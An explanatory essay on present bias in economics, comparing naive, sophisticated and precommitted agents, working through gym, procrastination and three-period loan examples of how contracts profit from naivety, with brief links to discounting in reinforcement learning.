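# Contracts and Rewards for Present-Biased Agents, Naive and Sophisticated

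## What separates a naive present-biased agent from a sophisticated one?

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now, beyond the ordinary discounting of the future. A present-biased agent makes plans that it later wants to drop. For example, on Monday it means to start a diet on Tuesday, and on Tuesday it means to start on Wednesday. Economists use present bias to explain procrastination and low saving, and some contract theorists study what happens when such an agent signs an agreement with a firm or an employer. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will want to drop the plan, and a naive agent does not. The two may behave differently even if they have the same preferences, so a contract that suits one can harm the other. The distinction also applies to AI systems that choose actions over time, since they too have to weigh a reward now against a reward later.

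*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most people would put the work off, even though the delay adds an hour. This example relies on intuition rather than experimental data. Economists call a reversal like this, where only the date has changed, time inconsistency.

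### Discount functions

A discount function D(x) is the weight that an agent puts today on utility x periods away, with D(0) = 1. The textbook assumption is exponential discounting:

D(x) = δˣ, with δ between 0 and 1.

With δ = 0.9, a benefit loses a tenth of its remaining weight with every period of delay, however far off it already is. Psychologists who studied animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed a different curve, hyperbolic discounting:

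D(x) = 1/(1 + kx), with k above 0.

This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, which produces preference reversals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next, with k = 1 per day. If the $100 is available today, it is worth 100 to the agent and the $110 is worth only 55, so the agent takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. The preference flips when the earlier payment is nine days away.

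Economists mostly use a simpler form. Phelps and Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflict within one person and named it quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, so that in period t the agent maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …),

where u is the utility of a single period. The parameter δ stands for long-run patience. The parameter β, when it is below 1, is the present bias: a single markdown on everything that is not happening now. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the values that Laibson used to plot the function, the next period has a weight of 0.594 and the one after it 0.588. Nearly all of the drop comes at the first step.

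Laibson used the simpler β-δ form for convenience, since it keeps most of the tractability of exponential discounting. In a later review, *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) argued that it also fits the psychology better than the hyperbolic form, because the bias is toward the present specifically and does not follow a gradual curve. They conceded that hardly any direct evidence compares the two forms. They relied instead on indirect evidence from experiments in which both options lie in the future. These tend to find little departure from exponential discounting, as the β-δ form predicts and the hyperbolic form does not.

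Their case against the exponential is stronger and rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose someone cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded over a year, that gives a discount factor of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, so this person would care about forty times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does. Any noticeable impatience from one day to the next therefore has to come from something other than δ. The review also warns that all of these functions apply to utility, not money, which matters for the dollar example above. Someone who can borrow or save has no reason to let present bias decide when a payment arrives, so recent experiments use unpleasant effort instead of cash.

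### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when an agent that is free to reconsider will stick to its original plan, assuming that it learns nothing new along the way. He answered that it must discount exponentially. At date τ, the agent trades off two neighbouring dates, s and s + 1, at the ratio D(s + 1 − τ)/D(s − τ). As τ grows, both delays shrink. For the agent to confirm its earlier choice in every possible situation, this ratio must stay constant, so D(x + 1)/D(x) must equal the same number, δ, at every delay x. Since D(0) = 1, this gives D(x) = δˣ.

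Quasi-hyperbolic weights break the condition only between the present period and the next, where the ratio is βδ. The ratio between any two consecutive future periods is δ. An agent therefore plans patiently for next month and the month after, but becomes impatient about the same two months once the first begins.

Strotz's theorem assumes that the weight on a date depends only on how far away it is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop this assumption and let the weights change with the agent's age. An agent is then consistent exactly when its weights at each later time are a rescaled copy of its original weights. An agent that cares equally about every period up to a fixed final date is consistent, although its discounting is not exponential. An agent that always looks two steps ahead is inconsistent. In one of their examples, a reward grows slightly with each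 step of waiting. The agent waits at the first step because it intends to collect at the second, reasons the same way at the second, and never collects the reward. Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, reaches the same conclusion about the economics literature, that inconsistency comes from measuring time from a moving present and the shape of the discount curve is secondary.

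### Perceived bias and the four agents

When an agent's preferences shift over time, its behaviour depends on both its discount function and what it expects to choose later. Economists treat the agent as a series of selves, one per period, each controlling only that period's choices. Strotz saw that such an agent might overlook the conflict between its selves, or might recognise it and either bind its later selves or plan around what they will choose.

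O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, describe the agent's self-knowledge with the perceived bias β̂ ("beta-hat"), the value of β that the agent expects its future selves to have. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β and predicts its own behavior correctly. A naive agent has β̂ = 1, so it expects to have no bias from tomorrow on, although it is biased today. A partially naive agent has a β̂ between β and 1, so it knows it will be biased but underestimates how much. In their model, it is also sure of its mistaken β̂ and assumes that its later selves will agree with it.

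The agent first predicts what future selves with bias β̂ would do, reasoning backwards from the last period. It then chooses the best action for today, given that prediction and its true bias β. Evans and colleagues wrote naive and sophisticated agents as short programs that use hyperbolic rather than quasi-hyperbolic discounting and differ in one argument. When the naive program simulates a choice three steps ahead, it keeps the delay counter at three, as if the future self would discount outcomes by their delay from today. The sophisticated program resets the counter to zero because the choice will be in the present for the self that makes it.

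A precommitted agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start, whatever it would prefer later. Its β̂ doesn't affect what it does, because its later selves can't change the plan. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where the hero has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. A sophisticated agent would often like to commit itself this way. If it can't, it has to choose among the plans it will actually follow.

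### The gym example

A small example separates the four agents. It comes, with one change, from Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, who used hyperbolic discounting where the version here uses quasi-hyperbolic weights. Joining a gym costs 1 today. Exercising costs 16 in the next period and brings a benefit of 30 in the period after that. The agent can go home at either stage, which gives 0 from then on. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 1. (The value 1/2 keeps the arithmetic easy and is not an estimate of anyone's bias.)

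At the start, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 + ½(−16 + 30) = 6. Going home is worth 0, so the plan looks good. One period later, the agent has already paid the fee and the effort is immediate. Exercising is now worth −16 + ½(30) = −1 and going home is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to go home.

The naive agent expects to exercise, so it pays the fee of 1 to join, then goes home without exercising. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) finds the same pattern in a more general model, in which a naive person puts considerable effort into starting a project and never finishes it. The sophisticated agent knows that it would not exercise after joining, so it stays at home to avoid wasting the fee. The precommitted agent joins and exercises.

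An agent is naive enough to join if its perceived bias β̂ is above 8/15, because it then expects its next self to exercise (−16 + 30β̂ > 0). But its true β is 1/2, so after joining it goes home instead of exercising.

| Agent | Perceived bias β̂ | Plan at the start | What it does | Payoff with β set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | Join and exercise | Joins, goes home | −1 |
| Partially naive, β̂ above 8/15 | 8/15 to 1 | Join and exercise | Joins, goes home | −1 |
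| Partially naive, β̂ below 8/15 | 1/2 to 8/15 | Stay home | Stays home | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 1/2 | Stay home | Stays home | 0 |
| Precommitted | Plays no part | Join and exercise | Joins, exercises | 13 |

Behavior changes abruptly at the threshold, so an agent that overestimates its future β by 0.04 behaves exactly like one that believes it will have no present bias. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If exercise costs 15.1 instead of 16, the threshold falls to about 0.503, and an almost perfectly self-aware agent wastes the fee. *Choice and Procrastination* shows more generally that severe procrastination in any given situation requires some minimum of naivety, but that for any degree of naivety there is a situation in which the agent procrastinates severely. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore thought economists were wrong to assume full sophistication, even if most people come close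 to it.

The sophisticated agent does better than the naive one here, but it still misses the 13. It would benefit from a rule that fined it, say, 2 for skipping the session. It would then prefer exercising (−1) to going home (−2), so it would join and never pay the fine. The naive agent sees no use for such a rule because it expects to exercise anyway.

A naive agent may stay naive even after wasting a fee or two. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) models an agent that remains too optimistic because it attributes its behaviour to other causes. In the gym case, it might conclude that exercise does less good than it had thought, without changing its opinion of its own willpower.

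### When foresight helps and when it hurts

A sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one, although the gym example might suggest otherwise. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed this in *Doing It Now or Later* with two examples that use the same four numbers.

In the first example, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and so miss that day's film. The films get better each week, and missing them lowers the person's utility by 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose. Again β = 1/2 and δ = 1. An unbiased agent writes the report on the first Saturday, losing 3.

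The naive agent compares a cost of 3 today with a cost of 5 next week, which it halves to 2.5, so it waits. On the second Saturday it compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and waits again. On the third it compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits again. On the last Saturday it has to miss the best film, at a cost of 13. It did not plan to miss that film until the third Saturday, when the fourth was the only date left.

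The sophisticated agent reasons backward from the last Saturday. It knows that on the third Saturday it would wait, because the cost of writing the report then is 8, while the cost of 13 on the fourth would count for only 6.5. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore mean writing the report on the fourth, which again counts for 6.5, so it would write the report at once for 5. Knowing this, it waits on the first Saturday, because the second Saturday's cost counts for 2.5 and writing the report immediately counts for 3. It finishes one week late and loses 2 compared with the unbiased agent, while the naive agent loses 10.

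In the version with rewards instead of costs, the person has a coupon for one of four films, shown on successive Saturdays and worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 at the moment of watching. An unbiased agent waits for the last. The naive agent also plans to wait and skips the first two films, but on the third Saturday it takes the 8, because the 13 a week away counts for only 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 8 on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday it would therefore take the 5, because waiting would get it only the 8, which counts for 4. On the first Saturday it takes the 3, because waiting would get it only the 5, which counts for 2.5. It ends up with the worst film because it foresees that it would give in the next week anyway, so it has no reason to resist today.

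In this one-task model, the sophisticated agent never acts later than the naive one. This limits procrastination when costs are immediate, but worsens the tendency to act too soon when rewards are immediate. Suppose that no single reward or cost exceeds X. With immediate costs, a sophisticated agent loses at most X(1 − β)/β, which is a ninth of X at β = 0.9 and approaches zero as β approaches 1. A naive agent can lose almost 2X at any β below 1, given enough periods in which to procrastinate. With immediate rewards, the first bound applies to the naive agent and the second to the sophisticated one.

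A tiny bias can do great harm, which is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that an agent with nearly consistent weights suffers little regret. For quasi-hyperbolic weights with δ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem's bound on regret is about 1 − β for each period that matters, so small losses can add up to a large one over many periods.

O'Donoghue and Rabin were cautious about generalizing from their examples. They suspected that a little uncertainty might stop some of the unravelling that hurts the sophisticated agent, and that naive people might partly learn. Also, the sophisticated agent no longer always acts before the naive one when the agent must act more than once. For example, with immediate rewards of 6, 11 and 21 over three periods, a sophisticated agent that may collect only one reward takes the 6. If it must collect two, it skips the 6, because that forces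 it to collect both the 11 and the 21. The naive agent takes the 6 and the 11. Their general rule is that foresight helps when the prospect of future lapses makes a lapse today more harmful, and hurts when it makes a lapse today seem less harmful. They expected foresight to help in most real settings, but did not prove it.

### Whose preferences count

Saying that the naive agent "loses" 10 favors one of its selves over the others. Economists usually judge the agent's welfare by its long-run preferences, which are its preferences with β set to 1. These are what the agent would want if asked beforehand, when none of the costs or rewards was immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend this choice partly by criticizing its main rival, the Pareto criterion, which ranks one outcome above another only if no self objects. They think that criterion ranks too few outcomes, since a single self can block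 a change that all the others want. In their 2015 review, they still expected long-run utility to prevail, but acknowledged that economists had not agreed on any criterion.

In the gym example, joining and then going home is worse than staying at home under both long-run preferences and the Pareto criterion, because the first self loses the fee and no later self gains anything. Exercising is better than not exercising under long-run preferences, by 13 to 0, but neither is better under the Pareto criterion, because the self that has to exercise would rather not. The harm from a wrong forecast is therefore easier to establish than the harm from present bias itself. The economist Asheim reaches a similar result for procrastination, showing that partial naivety lowers welfare under a new version of the Pareto criterion.

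Strotz doubted that the question had an answer, because he regarded a person over time as many individuals, and weighing one self against another raises all the problems of weighing one person against another. His practical advice was still close to the long-run view, since he would trust people to bind themselves as long as the binding did not start for a couple of years. A more recent challenge comes from *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, which pairs each model of non-exponential discounting with a time-consistent model that predicts the same behaviour, and proposes to measure welfare by the time-consistent one. By that measure, a person who saves little for old age may not need help, and Social Security cannot raise the welfare of people who discount non-exponentially if its internal rate of return is negative.

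### Terms from contract theory and machine learning

In contract theory, the principal is the party that designs the contract, here the gym. The agent is free to refuse, so the contract must satisfy the participation constraint, which requires it to look at least as good to the agent on the day of signing as the best alternative. In the example, the alternative is going home, worth 0, and the naive agent values the contract at 6, so it signs. The incentive constraint requires the agent to prefer the action the contract is meant to bring about when the time comes to act. This constraint fails in the example because exercising is then worth −1 and going home is worth 0. For a present-biased agent, the incentive constraint has a true version that uses β and an imagined version that uses β̂. The naive agent signs because the imagined version holds, but it later goes home because its actual preferences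 violate the true version.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. The score at each step is the reward. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which the system picks an action in each state of its environment. The value function gives, for each state s, the total discounted reward that the system can expect if it follows its policy from there:

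V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the expected value and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ does the work of δ. A system with γ = 0 is myopic: it weighs only the immediate reward. It would never join the gym, but it would never have planned to exercise either, so it is short-sighted without being inconsistent.

The distinctions in this section don't matter in the standard set-up, which discounts exponentially. Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting the naive, sophisticated and precommitted policies (they call the last "resolute") are all simply optimal policies. With any other discount function the three can differ, and which one a system ends up with then depends on how its developers train it. The precommitted policy may also need to count steps, which the other two don't have to do. It keeps using the weights from the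 first step, so its best action in a given state can depend on how many steps have already passed.

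## What price does a firm set for a present-biased customer?

The gym example took the joining fee as given. A real gym chooses its own prices, and it usually knows better than a new member how often new members turn up. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) finds that such a firm earns the most by charging less than cost for each use of an investment good such as exercise, where the effort comes first and the benefit later. It should charge more than cost for a leisure good such as gambling, where the pleasure comes first.

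### The two-part tariff

The firm offers a two-part tariff, a flat fee L plus a price p for each use. In period 0 the customer accepts or refuses, knowing only the distribution of the effort c that a visit will take in period 1. F(x) is the probability that c is at most x, and f is the density of F. In period 1 a customer who accepted pays L, learns c, and decides whether to go. Going lowers the customer's payoff by c + p in that period, and the firm incurs a marginal cost a. The benefit b of a visit arrives in period 2.

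Three cut-offs describe the customer's behaviour:

- At signing, the customer wants to go whenever c is below δb − p.
- The customer expects to go whenever c is below β̂δb − p.
- When the day comes, the customer goes only if c is below βδb − p.

Sophisticated customers expect to go exactly as often as they will. Naive customers expect to go exactly as often as they would like to.

The firm sets L as high as the customer will accept. Everything in the contract happens after signing, so β scales all of it equally and drops out. The highest acceptable fee is

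L = ∫ (δb − p − c) dF(c) − ū,

where the integral runs over every c up to β̂δb − p, and ū is what the customer would get by refusing. The firm's profit is

L − K + (p − a) · F(βδb − p),

where K is the cost of setting up an account. The customer's forecast determines L, but actual use determines the rest of the profit. Substituting L and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the first-order condition:

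p − a = −(1 − β̂)δb · f(β̂δb − p)/f(βδb − p) − [F(β̂δb − p) − F(βδb − p)]/f(βδb − p).

For a customer with no bias, both terms on the right are zero, so the firm charges p = a. For a present-biased customer, the two terms lower the price below cost for different reasons.

The first term reflects demand for commitment and is zero when β̂ = 1. Sophisticated customers know that they will go less often than they now want to, so they will pay a higher flat fee for a lower p, which makes going more attractive to the later self. For them the condition reduces to p = a − (1 − β)δb. The markdown of (1 − β)δb equals the part of the benefit that the later self ignores, so they go whenever the benefit covers the full cost of a visit, which is the efficient amount of use. The low price encourages them to go, as the fine for skipping a session did in the earlier gym example.

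The second term reflects customers' overestimates of their use, and it is zero when β̂ = β. Naive customers value a price cut on every visit they expect to make, but the firm gives it only on the visits they actually make. Suppose 100 naive members each expect to go with probability 0.40 but go with probability 0.28. If the firm was charging exactly its cost, cutting p by one cent lets it collect about 40 cents more in total flat fees, while it loses about 28 cents on visits.

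### A worked example

Let c be uniform on [0, 1], with b = 0.6, a = 0.2, β = 0.8 and δ = 1. There is no setup cost and no outside option, so K and ū are zero. A visit is efficient if c is below b − a = 0.4.

For a sophisticated customer, the markdown is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so p = 0.08. The customer goes if c is below 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4. Each visit gives the customer 0.52 − c after paying the price. Adding this up over c from 0 to 0.4 gives L = 0.128, so the customer breaks even. The firm loses 0.12 on each visit, an average of 0.048 per customer, which leaves a profit of 0.128 − 0.048 = 0.08.

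A fully naive customer also faces p = 0.08 and goes with probability 0.4, but expects to go with probability 0.52. Integrating 0.52 − c from c = 0 to c = 0.52 gives L = 0.1352. The extra 0.0072 pays for visits the customer expects to make, but never makes, on days when c is between 0.40 and 0.52.

| Customer | Price p | Expected use | Actual use | Flat fee L | Customer's payoff (β set to 1) | Firm's profit |
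|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (β = 1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0800 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| Sophisticated | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.1280 | 0 | 0.0800 |
| Partially naive (β̂ = 0.9) | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.1334 | −0.0054 | 0.0854 |
| Naive | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.1352 | −0.0072 | 0.0872 |

The naive customer's loss here comes from a flat fee that reflects a wrong forecast, not from the below-cost price. If the firm had to charge p = 0.2, the naive customer would expect to go with probability 0.40, would actually go with probability 0.28, and would still lose 0.0072. The loss grows quickly with naivety, and a customer whose forecast is off by half as much bears three quarters of it.

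If the firm cannot tell the two types apart and can offer only one contract, a flat fee of 0.1352 drives away the sophisticated customers, who value the contract at 0.128. The higher fee earns more only if more than about 92 percent of customers are naive. Otherwise the firm charges 0.128 and every customer breaks even.

The naive customer uses the good efficiently only because costs are uniform. The overestimation term depends on how many days fall between the actual and the expected cut-off, and with a flat density it gives a markdown of 0.12, the same as commitment would require. If easy days are rarer, with density 2c, the sophisticated customer still faces a price of 0.08, but the naive customer faces about 0.063 and goes whenever c is below about 0.417, which is slightly too often. If the density falls over the relevant range, the naive customer goes too seldom.

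### Goods with the pleasure first

For leisure goods, both types of customer instead give the firm a reason to set the price per use above cost. Sophisticated customers know that they will indulge more than they now want to, and will pay for a contract that makes each use expensive. Naive customers underestimate how often they will indulge, so they give too little weight to the price per use.

Suppose the immediate pleasure is uniform on [0, 1] and the later cost to the customer is 0.3, with a = 0.2 and β = 0.8 as before. Use is efficient if the pleasure exceeds 0.5. The firm charges p = 0.26 to both types, and both use the good with probability 0.50, though the naive customer expects 0.44. At a price equal to cost, both would use it with probability 0.56. The higher price therefore corrects the overuse even for naive customers, who did not seek help. Kőszegi (2014) notes this side benefit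 in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, a survey of the field. The naive customer still loses 0.0018 overall because of the flat fee.

### What competition changes

When many firms compete for the same customers, the price per use stays the same because it creates the most value as the customer sees it, and competition only changes who receives that value. The flat fee falls until firms make no profit. In the gym case, L drops to 0.048, which covers the loss on visits. Both types end up 0.08 better off than without a contract. The naive customer expected to gain 0.0872, so they are disappointed but no longer lose overall. In the leisure case, L becomes −0.03, so the firm pays people to sign up and recovers the money from the price per use.

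On this account, competition protects naive customers fairly well, at least when costs are uniform, and protects sophisticated customers completely, since they get the efficient contract at cost. But the account assumes that customers who have signed with one firm cannot buy from another. *Competition over Time‐Inconsistent Consumers* (Gottlieb, 2008) drops that assumption. Nothing changes for investment goods, because no rival can profitably undercut a gym that already charges less than cost per visit. For leisure goods, the price per use falls to marginal cost and the outcome is always inefficient. Kőszegi gives the example of a smoker who tries to limit his smoking by accepting a lump sum in return for agreeing to buy overpriced cigarettes from one shop. He can keep the money and buy from the shop next door.

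A government could restore the high price with a tax. Gottlieb finds that the best tax on leisure goods does not depend on how naive customers are. In the example above, this tax is 0.06 per use, the same as the firm's markup under an exclusive contract. For investment goods sold to partially naive customers, the best tax can be positive or negative and depends on quantities that are hard to estimate. The earlier calculation suggests that this is because naive customers may go to the gym too often or too rarely, depending on how their costs vary.

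### Automatic renewal and cancellation costs

DellaVigna and Malmendier also extended the model to three periods, so that the customer must decide whether to stay with the firm. If the customer is even slightly naive, the firm's most profitable contract in this extended model renews automatically, charges more later than at the start (back-loaded fees), and makes cancelling costly. This holds for both investment and leisure goods.

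A calculation simpler than their model shows why slight naivety is enough. Suppose the firm will charge the customer a fee of 1 in period 2 for an unwanted second term unless the customer cancels in period 1. Cancelling takes letters and phone calls, an immediate burden equivalent to a fee of 0.805. Again β = 0.8 and δ = 1. In period 1, the later fee counts for only 0.8, so the customer does not cancel. But beforehand, a customer with β̂ = 0.81 expects the fee to count for 0.81, and so expects to cancel.

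At signing, this customer allows for 0.805 of hassle and accepts the contract if the firm lowers the flat fee by that much. The customer then pays the renewal fee of 1, and the firm gains 0.195. It would gain the same from a fully naive customer but nothing from a sophisticated one, who foresees the fee and insists on an equal reduction at the start. In the two-part tariff above, a customer with β̂ = 0.81 loses only 0.0007. Renewal is so much more profitable because the customer counts on cancelling but never does. Many other contracts also include an option that customers count on and never take.

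The hassle had to be large in this calculation because the customer had a single chance to cancel. When customers can put the decision off, a much smaller cost will hold them. Andre, Heidhues and colleagues (2026), in *Procrastination and Competition Failure*, model fully naive customers who can switch to a cheaper provider at regular intervals of length W. Switching costs s at once, the cheaper provider charges pₛ, and r is the long-run discount rate. At each opportunity, the customer compares switching now with switching next time, and stays at any price up to

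pₛ + [1 + ((1 − β)/β) · 1/(1 − e^(−rW))] · rs.

An unbiased customer would accept a premium of only rs. A customer who can switch once a year, with β = 0.53 and a yearly discount factor of 0.99, would not bear a $20 switching cost to gain $950 in present value. Even at β = 0.9, they would pass up $218. The customer keeps putting off the switch, as the naive agent did with the Saturday report.

These customers also choose badly when they first sign up, which undermines the optimistic view of competition. They expect to leave soon, so they ignore the price that applies after an introductory offer. They also undervalue a longer offer, because they see it mostly as postponing the trouble of switching. If the alternative is free, as when the customer could just cancel, the same calibration implies that they value an extra free month at about a ninetieth of what it will save them. Firms therefore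 have little reason to compete by extending the offer. In the model's equilibrium, customers get a free introductory period that may be very short, and then pay the highest price at which they will stay.

Andre and colleagues support the mechanism with a survey of US consumers, who carried out only 39 percent of the switches they had planned. Respondents also chose between two equally good hypothetical providers, one of which offered three free months and then charged a third more. When they could cancel at any time, 52 percent chose the provider with the free months, compared with 12 percent when the contract locked them in for two years. This difference fits the theory well, but hypothetical choices cannot show how much real prices rise as a result. The model also implies a problem for regulators, because more frequent reminders to switch can raise prices. A customer who expects another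 chance soon finds it easier to wait.

### Do real contracts look like this?

DellaVigna and Malmendier compared their predictions with contracts for credit cards, gambling, health clubs, life insurance, mail order, mobile phones and holiday time-shares, and found a good match. Gyms commonly charge by the month or year and nothing per visit, although each visit costs them something. Credit card issuers offer low initial rates and earn their money from interest on later balances. Las Vegas hotels sell cheap rooms and profit from the casino. Contract terms that fit a theory are weaker evidence for it than direct observations of customer behavior, such as those in later studies of gym attendance, because other causes could produce the same terms.

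Magazines allow a sharper comparison, because publishers sell the same product by the copy and by subscription. Oster and Scott Morton, in *Behavioral Biases Meet the Market*, separate magazines that are fun to read now from those that pay off later. At the newsstand, a present-biased reader gives less weight to the later payoff but not to the immediate fun. A subscriber decides in advance, so this difference disappears. Publishers should therefore be able to charge relatively more for subscriptions to magazines that pay off later, and in their data these magazines do carry smaller subscription discounts. The working-paper version, Scott Morton and Oster's *Behavioral Decision-Making*, groups magazines with a future payoff together with those that are "meritorious for other reasons". The smaller discounts could therefore also arise because some people subscribe to a worthy magazine because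 they like to be seen with it.

Flat fees have several possible explanations other than present bias. Counting visits may cost a firm more than charging for each one would bring in. Customers may also prefer flat fees. Lambrecht and Skiera (2006), in *Paying too much and being happy about it*, found that many users choose a flat rate even when paying per use would be cheaper. They traced this partly to a dislike of bills that vary and partly to the "taxi-meter effect", in which watching the charge mount up spoils the enjoyment. Overconfidence is another possible explanation. Kőszegi's survey describes a model by Grubb in which customers overestimate how precisely they can predict their use, and firms respond with high charges for heavy use.

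These explanations account for individual contract terms better than for the whole pattern. A dislike of varying bills would favour flat fees for gambling and borrowing as much as for exercise, yet firms charge gamblers and borrowers by the amount they use. The cost of counting visits does not explain why memberships renew automatically. Lambrecht and Skiera also found that some users make the opposite mistake and pay per use when a flat rate would save them money. Naive present bias could cause that mistake for leisure goods, which customers use more than they expect to, but so could anything else that makes people underestimate their use.

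## How do contracts profit from an agent's naivety?

With a renewal clause, a firm profits from an option that the customer expects to take but never does. A firm that is free to write any contract can build the whole agreement around such an option. It offers the agent a menu of two options for a later date. The agent signs because of the baseline option, which it expects to choose, but when the date arrives it chooses the alternative option. The firm would lose money on the baseline, and offers it only because it expects the agent not to take it.

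### The two constraints

Take three periods. The agent signs in period 1. In period 2 it chooses between a baseline, which provides consumption b₂ at once and b₃ in period 3, and an alternative, which provides a₂ and a₃. The menu works if two constraints hold:

- Perceived choice: u(b₂) + β̂δu(b₃) ≥ u(a₂) + β̂δu(a₃). At signing, the agent expects to prefer the baseline.
- Incentive compatibility: u(a₂) + βδu(a₃) ≥ u(b₂) + βδu(b₃). In period 2, the agent actually prefers the alternative.

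Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, used this pair of constraints to study loans. Rearranged, they say that

βδ[u(b₃) − u(a₃)] ≤ u(a₂) − u(b₂) ≤ β̂δ[u(b₃) − u(a₃)].

The middle term is what the agent gives up in period 2 by taking the baseline, and the square brackets contain what it gains in period 3. The sacrifice must be small enough that the agent expects to make it, but large enough that it backs out in period 2. For a sophisticated agent, β̂ equals β, so the two limits are equal and the firm has no wrong forecast to exploit. If a present-biased agent is too optimistic, the limits differ and some sacrifices meet both conditions.

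### A three-period example

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with a fully naive agent. The agent has a total income of 1 and needs a firm to spread it over three periods. The interest rate is zero, β = 1/2, δ = 1, and the utility of consuming c is √c.

If the contract simply fixes consumption in each period, the agent wants the amounts that maximise √c₁ + ½(√c₂ + √c₃). These are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the agent values them at √(3/2), or about 1.225. Now another firm offers 8/27 in period 1, followed by a choice:

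| Option | Period 2 | Period 3 | Value the agent expects to see in period 2 | Value it actually sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 50/27 | 1.361 | 0.680 |
| Alternative | 8/27 | 7/81 | 0.838 | 0.691 |

The agent expects to be unbiased in period 2, so it expects to take the baseline. At signing, it values the new contract at √(8/27) + ½ × 1.361, which is again 1.225, so even a tiny extra payment would make it switch firms. In period 2 it halves the value of period 3 and takes the alternative, which it now values at 0.691, compared with 0.680 for the baseline. The firm therefore pays out 55/81 of the agent's income and keeps 26/81, or about 0.32. If the agent had taken the baseline, the firm would have paid out 58/27, more than twice what it received.

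The same contract also works on a partially naive agent with β = 1/2, as long as β̂ is above about 0.51. If the firm cut the last payment in the alternative from 7/81 to 6/81, the agent would be indifferent in period 2, and the contract would work at any β̂ above 1/2, provided the agent broke the tie in the firm's favour.

Competition would eliminate a profit of 0.32, because rivals would offer the agent more. When firms compete until they earn zero profit, the agent gets 4/9 in period 1 and a baseline of 0 in period 2 and 25/9 in period 3. It actually consumes 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 over the three periods. The next table shows the agent's long-run utility under each outcome, which here is the sum of the square roots of consumption in the three periods.

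| Contract | Actual consumption | Long-run utility | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amounts | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.633 | 0 |
| Menu that earns a profit | 8/27, 8/27, 7/81 | 1.383 | 0.32 |
| Menu under competition | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 1.667 | 0 |
| Best possible | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.732 | 0 |

A sophisticated agent would sign the contract with fixed amounts, so under competition the naive agent does slightly better than the sophisticated one.

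### Why the loss shrinks over a long contract

At signing, the agent values the menu at u(c₁) + βδu(b₂) + βδ²u(b₃). The firm wants to make b₃ as attractive as it can without the agent actually taking the baseline, so the incentive constraint holds with equality. Solving that constraint for u(b₃) and substituting gives

u(c₁) + δu(a₂) + βδ²u(a₃) − (1 − β)δu(b₂).

The last term is a pure loss, so the firm sets b₂ to zero. The remaining expression depends only on actual consumption, and β now discounts only the final period. Period 2 gets its full long-run weight of δ because each unit of utility added to period 2 of the alternative lets the firm promise 1/(βδ) more units in period 3 of the baseline. The agent values each promised unit at βδ², so the two β's cancel, leaving δ.

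The same thing happens at every date in a longer contract. The agent always expects to consume very little next period in return for a great deal later, but when next period comes, it puts the sacrifice off again, until the last period, when it no longer can. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that consumption under competition is what a time-consistent agent would choose if it discounted only the last period by β. As the number of periods grows, the last one matters less, and the loss in long-run utility goes to zero.

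The naive agent's loss shrinks quickly as the number of periods grows. With the same square-root utility and β = 1/2, but with δ = 0.9 and an interest rate that exactly offsets it, the agent loses 3.4 percent of the best possible long-run utility over 3 periods, 0.5 percent over 12, and less than 0.01 percent over 50. The sophisticated agent loses 5.7, 4.3 and 3.5 percent, so in this setting a naive agent that learned of its bias would end up worse off. The sophisticated agent's loss persists because it is biased on the day it signs, so it takes too much in period 1 and commits itself to less later. A gym contract causes the sophisticated customer no such loss, because everything in it happens after the day of signing.

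Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) corrected the theorem in *Corrigendum*, showing that the market may have no equilibrium if utility has an upper limit, as the original theorem assumed. A firm may then always gain by moving more of the baseline's consumption into the future, so no contract is best. The result holds whenever an equilibrium exists, and one always exists if utility is unbounded, as with the square root.

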